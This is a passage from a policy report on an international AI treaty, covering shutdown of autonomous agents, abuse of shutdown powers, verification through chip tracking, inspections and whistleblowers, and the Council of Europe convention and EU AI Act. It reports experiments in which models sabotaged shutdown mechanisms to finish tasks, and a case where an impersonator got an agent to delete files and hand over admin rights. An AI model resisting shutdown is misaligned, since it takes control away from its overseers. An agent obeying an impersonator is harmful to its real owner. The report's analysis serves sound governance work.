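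Shutting down agents that run in several countries also requires coordination. When the Conficker computer worm began infecting machines in 2008, security companies, internet registries and service providers formed a voluntary group to contain it. One participant recalled that the group couldn't force anyone to do anything, because members would quit. A treaty could instead require the companies behind a large group of agents to agree, before the agents start, on a shutdown plan that covers who acts first and how to confirm that everything has stopped.

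Agents may also interfere with the switch. Perez cites a set of experiments comprising more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs so that they could finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the developer's standing instructions than when it was in the user's message. The scenarios were artificial, and the models may have recognised them as tests. In a separate set of more realistic scenarios, models misbehaved about 16 per cent of the time in situations involving shutdown.

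The shutdown mechanism should be outside the agent. An agent can act only through software and accounts that somebody else controls, so a cloud company can revoke the agent's passwords without its cooperation. The company must also verify the identity of anyone who orders a shutdown. In one documented case, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner, and the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave him its administrator privileges. A treaty that lets many officials order shutdowns also gives criminals more people to impersonate.

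Shutdown can also become difficult after a system has worked well for years. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that an organisation can keep the legal right and the physical means to turn a system off and still have no workable alternative. The staff who used to do the work may have left. Perez would therefore require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service without AI, such as assessing urgent patients or authorising payments. Regular practice would show whether they could do this.

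Shutting down an AI agent safely also takes planning. In July 2013, a freight train carrying crude oil stood on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, held partly by air brakes that needed a running locomotive. Firefighters put out a fire in the engine and left it switched off, in line with the railway's instructions. The brakes lost air pressure, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Stopping an agent that balances an electricity grid or manages a chemical process could be dangerous in a similar way, so its shutdown plan has to specify who or what takes over.

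Shutting down an agent does not reverse what it has already done. Perez suggests delaying payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo, so that a person can cancel them before they take effect. This would also make the speed of a shutdown order less critical.

### Political abuse

A government could use shutdown powers for purposes unrelated to safety, such as punishing a company that had criticised it, protecting a domestic competitor or shutting down a chatbot before an election. Uganda's government cut off the internet on the eve of the January 2021 election and kept it off for about five days. As more people get their news and advice through AI systems, governments will be more tempted to misuse a power to withdraw a model.

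China's existing rules let regulators suspend an AI service, but Perez concludes that the rules exist mainly to control information rather than to stop dangerous systems. If a treaty required every party to hold shutdown power without limiting its use, some governments could cite it to justify censoring a service.

An international shutdown power has its own dangers. A state that held one of the keys to foreign chips could threaten to withhold it during a trade dispute, and a council majority could order repeated stops to slow a rival's industry. The June directive was an American measure that cut off users worldwide, so such measures can also affect countries that are not hostile.

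Perez proposes safeguards for emergency orders. Each order would identify the activity to stop, limit the disruption to other users and give the reasons for it. It would expire after a short period unless officials showed again that it was necessary. It would also set out the conditions for resuming and name who could certify that the company had met them. The company could have the order reviewed promptly.

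Court review of a shutdown order can fail if officials reissue the order after it is blocked. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the ban as too broad, so the government withdrew it and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court later held that this did not violate the first ruling. A treaty should require new evidence for a second order against the same system, and let the reviewing court treat a nearly identical order as the one it already blocked.

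Other parties to the treaty could provide a further check if governments had to send the treaty body every shutdown order that affected those parties' users, along with the reasons for it, within a day. The full evidence might have to stay secret because it could describe a way around a model's safeguards, so a small group of security-cleared experts from several countries could examine it. They would sometimes be wrong, but a government that wanted to shut down an opponent's chatbot would have to persuade experts who did not work for it.

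Barnett and colleagues, who want governments to prepare for a global halt, acknowledge that their measures would significantly expand international authority over AI. They argue that controlling dangerous systems after release would require far more intrusion, if it were possible at all. This is a good argument for monitoring a few hundred large data centres, but a weaker one for some of their other measures, such as tracking the location and affiliation of key researchers. Those measures would be intrusive from the first day, even if no dangerous system ever appeared.

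## Verification of compliance

Verification would include monitoring large data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses "verification" for any tool or process that gives one party more confidence that another is following an agreement's rules, usually by detecting violations.

International verification differs from domestic inspection. When the Canadian authority inspects a Canadian developer, it acts under Canadian law and presumably wants to find any breach. A foreign government also has to consider that Canada and the developer may be hiding a breach together. Enforcement, meaning action to deter or respond to a breach, comes later and is usually someone else's responsibility. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports suspected breaches to the UN Security Council but cannot punish anyone itself.

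### What each power needs

To verify a training licence, inspectors must establish that the developer trained the model it described and that nobody in the country carried out another large training run without a licence. The second is much harder to establish because it concerns every chip in the country.

Checking for hidden incidents is harder still, because no government can prove that nothing happened. Inspectors could compare a developer's logs with complaints from victims and interview the staff who handle alerts. At OpenAI, the warning of 27 June was in the records, and several people remembered it. Without logs, inspectors would have only people's memories to rely on, so the treaty should treat missing logs as a breach in themselves.

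Shutdown is the easiest obligation to check, at least in a known data centre, where a meter shows whether the chips are drawing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a system in which operators switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors keep checking that the chips stay off. But a meter cannot detect a copy of a model stored on an unplugged disk. The version that OpenAI found still running in late July also suggests that a company could honestly but wrongly declare that everything had stopped.

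### Tracking chips from the factory

Advanced AI chips are fairly easy to track when new, because so few firms can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than twenty factories fabricate leading AI chips.

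Inspectors at the factory would count the chips produced and give each one an identity number that is hard to forge. The packaging plant, the server maker and the shipper would each report what they received and passed on. The data centre would register the chips on arrival, and inspectors would visit to check a sample. Someone would also have to witness the destruction of worn-out chips, because chips falsely reported as broken could supply a second data centre. If the numbers at two stages differ, inspectors would know to start looking between those stages.

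Nobody tracked existing chips this way. Koopmanschap and Barten use estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres gives the location of only about 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the remaining chips but might still leave about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s in one cluster could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days, but they would need about a gigawatt of power, so a secret cluster would almost certainly be much smaller.

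A chip could also report its own location. Servers at known places would send it signals and time the replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, but anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart thought secure versions were at least two years away, whereas a register and physical inspections could start at once.

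### Looking for hidden sites

Without complete chip records, states would have to look for the buildings that house the chips. The table shows what is visible from outside, as Koopmanschap and Barten describe it, and how long each site would need to reach two of the training thresholds discussed earlier. The calculation uses the same assumption as before, that each chip achieves 40 per cent of 10^15 operations per second.

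| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Many cooling towers or large chillers | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those on a hospital or supermarket | 29 days | 8 years |
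| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 79 years |

Satellites can usually find sites with 10,000 chips or more that are not deliberately hidden. This would help verify a limit of 10^26 FLOP. It would not be enough for the MIRI draft's prohibition at 10^24 FLOP, because a site with 1,000 chips could violate it within a month and look like a supermarket in satellite images. A treaty with a lower threshold therefore has to depend more on chip tracking.

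The evidence for the 10,000-chip figure is thin. It comes from one image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could split one training run.

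Electricity records might help reveal a hidden data centre, because data centres draw nearly constant power day and night. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and a government hiding a data centre would not hand over honest records. It might even put the chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers using heat, sound and images to find such sites, which had not been seriously studied before. A builder would probably need help from one of the few companies with experience of underwater data centres, and that company's employees could reveal the project.

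### Inspecting declared sites

Once a state has declared a data centre, inspectors can compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) takes this practice from the IAEA. The inspectors then check the identity numbers of a random sample of chips. If 1 per cent of the chips are missing or swapped, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 - 0.99^300). Tamper-evident cameras and seals cover the time between visits.

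Inspectors also need to know what the chips computed. In "compute accounting", the operator records every job, and inspectors check whether the jobs add up to the site's total capacity. Suppose a site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days, and its records account for 6.9 million. At 1.44 x 10^18 operations per chip-hour, the missing 300,000 could have performed 4.3 x 10^23 FLOP. The gap is only 4 per cent of capacity, but if it continued for three months, it would be enough for a run above 10^24 FLOP. Chips often stand idle for innocent reasons, such as poor management, so inspectors would have trouble telling whether a gap concealed a small secret run.

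Inspectors can test a developer's training records by repeating parts of a declared run. The developer supplies its data, its code and copies of the model saved before and after a randomly chosen stretch of training. Inspectors run that stretch again on computers both sides trust and check that the result roughly matches the later copy. A developer might still construct false records that pass this test. States would also have to build the trusted computers first.

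*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world without needing a processor that both sides trust. The recording would provide evidence of how the operator used the chips, but someone would still have to work out whether that use was allowed. The method would not help find hidden sites.

A simpler approach is to make forbidden training impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. The slow connections can carry the text that a finished model reads and writes, but not the much larger amount of data that groups must exchange to train a model together. Inspectors could then check cables and switches without seeing any code.

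Challenge inspections are the usual tool for checking sites that a state has not declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the best-developed procedure. Any party can demand an inspection of any site in another party's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The inspected state can negotiate over access, but must let the inspectors inside the perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

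No party has ever requested a challenge inspection. A request is a public accusation, and a search that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser. Under an AI treaty, the 108 hours would also give a developer enough time to delete every file. Removing 10,000 chips unnoticed would be much harder, so a challenge inspection is better suited to finding hardware than to proving how someone used it.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

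Large AI projects involve many people who might report a violation. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. With 20 people, it would be 18 per cent. A state that wanted to cheat would therefore use a small, loyal team, and AI that can do more of the engineering would make such a team easier to assemble.

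Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors meet employees regularly and in person, which makes it harder for a government to keep a potential whistleblower away from them. Employees could also see some of what their employer had told the inspectors, so that they could report false declarations. In ordinary interviews, inspectors would look for inconsistencies between people's accounts. Both methods could begin quickly, but nobody knows how well they would work in a country that punishes the families of informers.

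Intelligence agencies can look for violations without permission. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies, and an Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. But American and British intelligence was badly wrong about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. Intelligence should therefore be grounds for an inspection, and only rarely for a finding of guilt. Most parties would also depend on what the largest agencies chose to share. Baker and colleagues suggest that a smaller state might trust the United States to watch China closely, and China to watch the United States, because each has its own reasons to do so.

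### Six layers

Baker and colleagues organise these methods around four claims that verifiers must check:

- Developers used their declared chips as they said they did.
- That use complied with the rules.
- Known data centres did no large undeclared work.
- Nobody has a large hidden cluster.

They then propose six "layers", each a set of similar methods that could in principle check all four claims without help from the others.

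| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip signs a record of what it computed | Exists in part, but not secure enough against a state | Flaws may be impossible to repair without replacing the chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips | Needs development | The strongest version requires new hardware beside the chips |
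| Physical sensors | Power and other readings show whether declared jobs explain the chips' activity | Needs development | Small violations disappear in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Usable now | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff within an agreed scope | Usable now | People may lie well |
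| National intelligence | States use informers, intercepted signals and hacking | In use in other fields | Other parties cannot easily check the evidence |

The three layers that are ready depend on people, and the three technical ones could probably be circumvented today. Replacing 4 million insecure H100s would cost about $120 billion for the chips alone. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images, cameras and searches for hidden clusters useful only as supplements because a determined state could get around them. Scher and Thiergart put more weight on inspectors, arguing that greater physical access can often make up for missing technology. Their approach is more practical for a treaty in the next few years, provided that states will grant the access.

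*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty hardware methods and also finds that the ones a treaty most needs, including meters on chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, are the least mature. It cites an estimate that on-chip methods need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely, a total of five and a half to eight years. Software can already distinguish AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy, but only when nobody is trying to fool it.

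Ansari notes that neither the EU's compute threshold nor the revoked American one came with an independent way to verify what developers reported. Ansari would require hardware that shows when someone has tried to break into it, but would not require it to withstand a state's attempt.

### What layers add

Suppose chip records, interviews and satellite images each have a 0.5 chance of detecting a secret training run. If the three methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5^3 = 0.125, so together they detect 87.5 per cent of secret training runs, compared with 50 per cent for any one method alone.

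Now suppose that 30 per cent of violations occur where none of the three methods can detect them, such as at an underground site with unrecorded chips and a small staff of loyal officers. If each method still catches half of all violations, it must catch 0.5/0.7, or 71 per cent, of the detectable ones. The chance that all three miss a detectable violation is about 0.29^3 = 0.023, so together they catch 0.7 x (1 - 0.023), or 68 per cent, of all violations.

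| Violations that no method can see | Caught by three methods together |
|---|---|
| None | 87.5% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 20% | 76% |
| 30% | 68% |
| 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% |

In the bottom row, the second and third methods add nothing. Methods that share a 30 per cent blind spot can never catch more than 70 per cent of violations, however many are used. Money is therefore better spent on adding a method that fails for different reasons, such as a whistleblower programme alongside satellites, than on a better satellite.

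The real figure could be lower, because a state that knows about a blind spot will put its project there. Baker and colleagues make the same point about their four claims. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of false declarations but only 20 per cent of hidden clusters, a rational state that wanted to cheat would build a hidden cluster, and the system would be about 20 per cent effective.

More methods also produce more false alarms. If each of the three wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent sites in a year, 14 per cent of those sites will be flagged by at least one method. With 200 sites, that means about 29 investigations a year of states that have done nothing wrong, and parties may start to ignore the results.

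### Agents in operation

Most of these methods are designed for large training runs, but a treaty on autonomous AI must also cover what agents do after training. Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy lists twenty methods for controlling models in use, and the basic technology for fifteen of them is already commercial. Companies count the computation behind each request, identify their customers and suspend accounts, mostly for billing and security.

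Those methods work when the company running the model cooperates. Against a state running models on its own servers, Ansari rates seventeen of the twenty methods inadequate and three partly effective. The three are hardware that proves which software it ran, cryptographic signatures on an agent's use of tools, and limits on the number of requests. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, though a second rater scored seven of the methods and agreed exactly on five.

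Ansari also names five methods that would be central to an agreement between states: the proof of software, the signatures, monitoring where companies process requests, restricting where they may do so, and reporting the results of capability tests. At present, the location data show where a company routes a request but not which chips handle it, and the test reports depend on trusting the developer. A treaty body would have to turn both into evidence that a suspicious government could accept.

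Agents are harder to verify than training mainly because they can run on far fewer chips. About 1,200 agents used the message board at OpenAI. If that many ran on a model with 100 billion parameters and each produced 50 tokens a second, they would need about 2 x 10^11 operations per token, or 1.2 x 10^16 a second in total. That would take roughly 30 to 120 H100s, depending on how efficiently the chips run, and these would fit in one or two shipping containers. The methods in Baker and colleagues' survey are meant for activities that use thousands of chips over several months.

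The work agents do is also harder to judge than a training run. A training run is one long job that inspectors can sample, while agents carry out millions of short ones. A permitted security test may differ from an attack by a single network address. An operator can change an agent's tools or permissions as soon as an inspector leaves. Some models display their reasoning, but the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Reading customers' requests would resemble telephone surveillance more than factory inspection, and many countries' privacy laws might forbid it.

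Scher and Thiergart's most promising idea is to keep a model's weights inside a closely watched data centre, so that inspectors know about every copy. This could work for a new frontier model under strict security, but not for models that anyone can download. A treaty could therefore verify how large cloud companies run agents for customers, but verifying a promise not to run a small group of agents in secret would depend mostly on intelligence gathering and on victims noticing an attack.

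### Inspection and secrecy

Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own draft. Developers fear the theft of model weights and training methods, and governments fear the exposure of military secrets. A state may also suspect that inspectors are mapping its data centres as targets, although the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

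Model weights are easier to protect than most secrets because they are large. A model with 100 billion parameters might take up 100 gigabytes, and a monitoring device that could send out only 1,000 bytes a second would need about three years to leak it. Baker and colleagues describe a secure computer room that limits outgoing data in this way. The verifying side supplies and operates the computers, while the inspected side controls the outer room, blocks radio signals and checks everything that leaves. Once the model is in the room, the only output may be a "pass" or "fail" result.

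Trade secrets are harder to protect, since a valuable training method may fit on one page. The inspected side could insist on reading the test program beforehand to check that it copies nothing useful, but a developer that knows the test can prepare its model to pass. Some chips can run an agreed program on data that neither side fully reveals. The UK's AI Security Institute has used this feature in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy tools. This approach suits partners that already trust each other, because researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken similar protections.

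Chemical weapons inspectors have dealt with military and commercial secrets for almost thirty years. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on "managed access", a state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. Chemical companies helped governments hold trial inspections before the convention existed, and inspectors now visit their plants routinely. Inspectors at a military data centre could similarly count chips and read power meters with the screens switched off. They would learn how much computing the site could do, but not what the computing was for.

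The chemical and nuclear weapons inspectorates have both done better with declared sites than with secret ones. By July 2023 the chemical inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but UN investigators found that it used sarin again in 2017. In Iraq, IAEA inspectors spent years checking declared material at Tuwaitha, and learned only after the 1991 Gulf War that part of a secret weapons programme had been running at the same site.

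States responded to the Iraqi case with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional agreement that gives the IAEA access to more places at short notice and lets it collect environmental samples. Particles of enriched uranium can remain on a wall for years after the equipment is removed. A computation leaves nothing comparable once someone wipes the disks, so AI inspectors would depend more on records made while it was running.

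Those records depend on continued consent. In June 2022 Iran began removing 27 IAEA cameras, and the agency's director warned that within three or four weeks the agency would no longer be able to reconstruct what had happened since. A training run above 10^24 FLOP could start and finish in that time at a site with 1,500 chips. An AI treaty would therefore need to let inspectors require a site to power down as soon as its cameras stop, without waiting to learn why.

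## Regional agreements as templates

An inspectorate with the power to shut down data centres would need the consent of every state that has large ones, which might take many years to win. A smaller group of states could agree on less, start sooner and hope that others followed. Europe has two binding texts on AI that might serve as models: the EU AI Act, which is in force, and a Council of Europe convention that has yet to take effect.

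### How an agreement spreads

Countries outside a region can join its agreement and take on its duties, or copy the text into their own laws without joining. Companies can apply the agreement's rules everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. Legal scholars call this the Brussels effect when the rules come from the EU. Regional systems can also accept one another's tests or licences while keeping their own rules.

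Any state can copy a licensing law or a domestic power to order a shutdown. But copying the text doesn't entitle a state to be warned about an escaped agent or to ask another country to stop one, because those rights depend on promises between governments. Companies can extend their own testing to every market, but they can't give a regulator powers that its parliament hasn't granted.

Mutual recognition can create such promises, but the agreements must be kept up to date as rules change. The EU and Japan accepted each other's data protection rules in January 2019, which lets companies send personal data freely between the two. Switzerland had a similar arrangement with the EU for medical devices. In May 2021, new EU rules took effect before the two sides had updated their agreement, and Swiss manufacturers had to appoint representatives in the EU and relabel their products. AI rules change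 faster than rules on medical devices, so lapses like this could be common.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). Parties would have to protect human rights, privacy, equality and democratic processes wherever AI might affect them. They would also have to give people a way to complain about AI systems that significantly affect their rights, and to identify, monitor and document risks throughout a system's life.

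The table compares the convention with the three powers that a treaty on autonomous AI might create.

| Power | Nearest duty in the convention | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Require testing before first use and after significant changes, "where appropriate" | Any need for permission |
| Incident reporting | Exchange information, "as appropriate", about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | A definition of an incident, a deadline and a named recipient |
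| Shutdown authority | Assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban | The power to stop a particular system, and any duty to act on the assessment |

The convention therefore contains a weak form of incident reporting and lacks the other two powers.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is less strict with private companies than with governments. It applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each party chooses between applying the same principles and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles, the EU will apply them through the AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures, according to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

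A committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) regretted that the draft convention did not cover public and private actors equally, and wanted member states to apply its principles to companies in full. Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that negotiating the treaty within the Council of Europe affected how it covers them. A treaty on frontier AI could not copy the clause that treats the two differently, because private companies build almost all frontier models.

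The convention excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Those security activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, so Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) slightly overstates the security clause in calling it a blanket exemption. But the convention gives other parties no means of checking compliance.

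Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research model in the Hugging Face incident might or might not have been exempt, because it was unreleased but its agents entered a real company's systems, which could affect privacy. The duty to exchange information covers risks that arise in research, so a party in the position of the United States would have had some duty to share what it learned, though the words "as appropriate" would have let it decide how much and when.

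Monitoring relies on the parties' own reports, which each must submit to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations and help to settle disputes, but it cannot send inspectors. Each party must also have an independent domestic body with the powers and resources to oversee compliance. This requirement is worth copying because a national AI authority would need the same independence.

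The convention had 21 signatories after Albania signed in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe. They include the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, so at least four more signatories have to ratify. At least three of them must be Council of Europe member states, which the EU is not. Even if all four ratified in December 2026, the convention's waiting period would delay its entry into force until 1 April 2027.

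A country that did not help negotiate the treaty can join only once the treaty is in force, and only if every party agrees. Kenya and Singapore, for example, could not join today. Eleven states from outside the organisation took part in the negotiations. Five were Latin American, and none came from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia, as Schwab and colleagues note. Only five of the eleven have signed, including one Latin American country, Uruguay. Cameroon and Ghana joined the drafting committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final.

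### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in all 27 member states without national laws to adopt it. National courts must follow it even where a domestic law conflicts. If a government fails to carry it out, the European Commission can take that government to the EU's court, which can impose fines. No treaty body for AI is likely to have anything comparable.

The EU AI Act divides enforcement between Brussels and the member states. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the AI Office, part of the Commission, handles general-purpose models directly, while national authorities handle most other AI systems in their countries. The AI Office can demand documents and have outside experts evaluate a model, including its source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these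 powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

The EU AI Act's division of work between a central office and national authorities would suit a treaty quite well. One expert office can deal with the few frontier developers, but the uses of AI are far too numerous for a central body. The EU can run such an office because its members have already given the Commission and the court real authority over them. Members of ASEAN and the African Union have not given their regional bodies such authority, so they could copy the Act's text more easily than its enforcement.

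The EU AI Act requires incident reporting and gives regulators some power to withdraw models, but it does not require a licence for a frontier model. A developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute must register it by notifying the Commission within two weeks, and may then continue without approval. Some high-risk products do need a certificate from an independent assessor before sale.

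Developers outside the EU have to comply with the Act if they offer their models there. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the enforcement powers cover OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to supply information. The law firm Cooley adds that the Act's rules on AI systems extend to importers and distributors. However, the Act does not cover models that a foreign company never offers in the EU.

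The timetable has changed since the Act passed. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the first substantive amendment, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, about eight months after the Commission proposed it. That was six days before many of the rules on high-risk systems would have applied.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring |
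| August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Commission enforcement of those duties; rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI |
| December 2026 | Two new bans, aimed at sexual images made without consent and at child sexual abuse material |
| August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and credit, originally due in August 2026 |
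| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices, originally due in August 2027 |

National Law Review warns against reading the amendment as a general pause, and it is right about frontier models. The delays apply to high-risk uses, and the amendment expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. Under the Commission's original proposal, the office would supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include many agents. But developers had duties for a year before anyone could enforce them. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) notes that the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

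Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement among researchers about whether companies will apply the EU's AI rules worldwide, as they did with many of its data protection rules. Christoph argues that a developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and give the full risk assessments and disclosures only to European customers, since keeping two sets of documents costs little once the model exists. Data protection was different because companies had to rebuild the systems that stored their data, and then had no reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. Iradukunda argues that companies will apply the AI rules worldwide because the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and making a separate model for each market would cost too much.

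Each argument seems sound, but for different duties. Better security against theft of a model's weights protects every customer, whereas a developer can easily limit a disclosure to Europe. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta refused. A company can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with a new family of models that could process images. The Brussels effect is therefore likely to spread cheap safety measures further than expensive ones.

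### Voluntary approaches in other regions

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a guide to AI governance and ethics in February 2024 and a supplement on generative AI in January 2025. The guide offers principles and a risk assessment template, mostly for companies that use AI, and is not binding. ASEAN decides by consensus, so a voluntary guide was probably the most its members could have agreed on quickly. Members can still go further on their own, as Vietnam has with a binding AI law.

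The African Union endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024. The strategy puts more weight on skills, data, computing infrastructure and economic development than on control of frontier models, which is reasonable for a region with little computing power. Its recommendations that governments write national strategies and strengthen their laws are not binding. The union's record with binding technology rules suggests that a treaty would be slow to take effect. It adopted the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data in June 2014, but the convention came into force only in 2023, after its fifteenth ratification.

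National laws may come sooner than a continental treaty. Schwab and colleagues found that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers among the twenty jurisdictions they studied. If neighbours copied those laws, Africa could end up with fairly similar rules without a treaty. The African Union could then concentrate on what separate laws cannot supply, such as a shared list of contacts for incidents.

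The Nordic and Baltic countries have a narrower plan. Norway will make the safety of the most advanced models its main priority when it chairs their cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). It plans to follow up on the Call for Control it launched with Finland. At the meeting in Copenhagen on 6 November, the region's ministers also agreed that their countries rely too heavily on a few providers of digital services and infrastructure.

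None of this is binding, but the eight countries are small, trust one another and already share many rules, since six are in the EU and the other two, Norway and Iceland, are in its single market. They could run joint incident exercises or pool their testing staff within a year, which no global body is likely to manage.

### Four earlier agreements

Regional agreements on other subjects show how long it can take for rules to spread. The table gives the main dates.

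| Agreement | Opened for signature | In force | How it spread | Time it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention 108 on data protection | January 1981 | October 1985 | New members, and copied laws | 32 years to the first party outside the Council of Europe |
| Budapest Convention on Cybercrime | November 2001 | July 2004 | New members, and copied laws | 5 years to US ratification |
| Treaty of Tlatelolco | February 1967 | April 1969 | Similar treaties in four other regions | 18 years to the first of them |
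| Argentine-Brazilian nuclear inspectorate | July 1991 | December 1991 | No other region copied it | More than 35 years without a copy |

Convention 108, another Council of Europe treaty, sets basic principles for handling personal data. It also stops parties from blocking data transfers to one another on privacy grounds alone, which gave governments a commercial reason to join. Britain passed its first data protection law in 1984 largely so that it could ratify the convention, because it feared that other countries would cut off its data-processing industry.

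The convention spread beyond Europe much later. Uruguay became the first non-European party in 2013, and seven more countries in Africa and Latin America had joined by 2019. By then the EU restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection, and joining the convention counted in a country's favour. More than 140 countries now have data protection laws, many of them close to European models. Access to the EU's market probably did more to produce these laws than the convention did.

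The Budapest Convention spread faster because members got practical help. Police who need another country to preserve data can reach a contact there at any hour. The United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa helped write the text. American ratification in 2006 made membership much more valuable because American companies held so much of the evidence. About 80 states are now parties, and many others have used the text as a model for their own criminal laws.

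China and India never joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, and Russia never signed it even though it belonged to the Council of Europe until 2022. Russia instead promoted a rival UN convention on cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. An AI agreement drafted mainly by Europeans could also prompt a rival, and the Chinese-led AI organisation in Shanghai would be an obvious place to negotiate one.

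The Council of Europe's AI convention also appears to be gaining ratifications more slowly than the Budapest Convention on cybercrime did. Both treaties require five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states. The Budapest Convention had four 27 months after it opened for signature and received the fifth a month later. The AI convention appears to have one at the same point, in December 2026.

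The Treaty of Tlatelolco bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean. Governments there began working on it after Soviet missiles in Cuba nearly led to nuclear war in 1962. The treaty could take full effect only when every state in the region had ratified it and the nuclear powers had signed its protocols, but any state could waive those conditions for itself. This allowed the treaty to take effect in 1969 among the states that had done so. Argentina did not ratify it until 1994, and Cuba, the last state to ratify, did so in 2002.

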